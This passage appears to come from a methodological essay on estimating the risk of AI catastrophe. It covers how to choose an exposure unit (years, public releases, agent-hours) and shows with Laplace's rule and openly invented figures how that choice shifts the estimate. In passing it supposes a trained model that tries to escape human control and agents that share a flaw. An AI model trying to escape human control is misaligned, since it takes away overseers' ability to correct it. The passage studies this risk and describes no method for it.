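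A good unit matches the way the harm happens. If agents occasionally make mistakes while using passwords, the risk grows with the number of tasks. If training can produce a model that would try to escape human control, each new model is a better unit, and running a thousand extra copies of the same model may add little risk. An analyst concerned with both risks should calculate them separately and combine the results.

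The unit should also be countable. Outsiders can count years and public releases, but they need company records to count training runs or agent-hours. Even the investigators of the July attack could only estimate the number of agents. An agent-hour rate that nobody can check may be less useful than a rougher rate per model.

Exposures should be close to independent, given what we know. Agent-hours are not independent while we don't know whether a model has a flaw that all its agents share. They come closer if we first estimate the chance of such a flaw and then estimate how often agents with it would cause a catastrophe. The calculation for the 5% flaw did this, using the model as the unit for the flaw and the agent-hour as the unit for triggering it.

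The choice of unit should not change the estimate, but it can. We illustrate this by applying Laplace's rule to the four years since the end of 2022. After n safe exposures, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m will also be safe. The table uses invented figures for releases and agent-hours.

| Exposure unit | Safe exposures so far | Exposures next year | Chance of catastrophe next year |
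|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| Public release | 200 | 50 | 20% |
| Agent-hour | 100 million | 260 million | 72% |

Applied to four years without an AI catastrophe, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the coming year at 17% if we count exposure in years, about the same if we count releases, and 72% if we count agent-hours. None of these is a serious estimate, because the rule gives high figures when the record is short. Years and releases nearly agree because releases arrive at a steady rate. Agent-hours give a much higher figure because the coming year would bring more than twice as many as all the earlier years combined. An analyst could therefore choose the unit that alarms or reassures people. Readers can check for this if the analyst publishes the number of exposures with the rate and explains why the danger should grow with the chosen unit, such as agent-hours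 rather than years.
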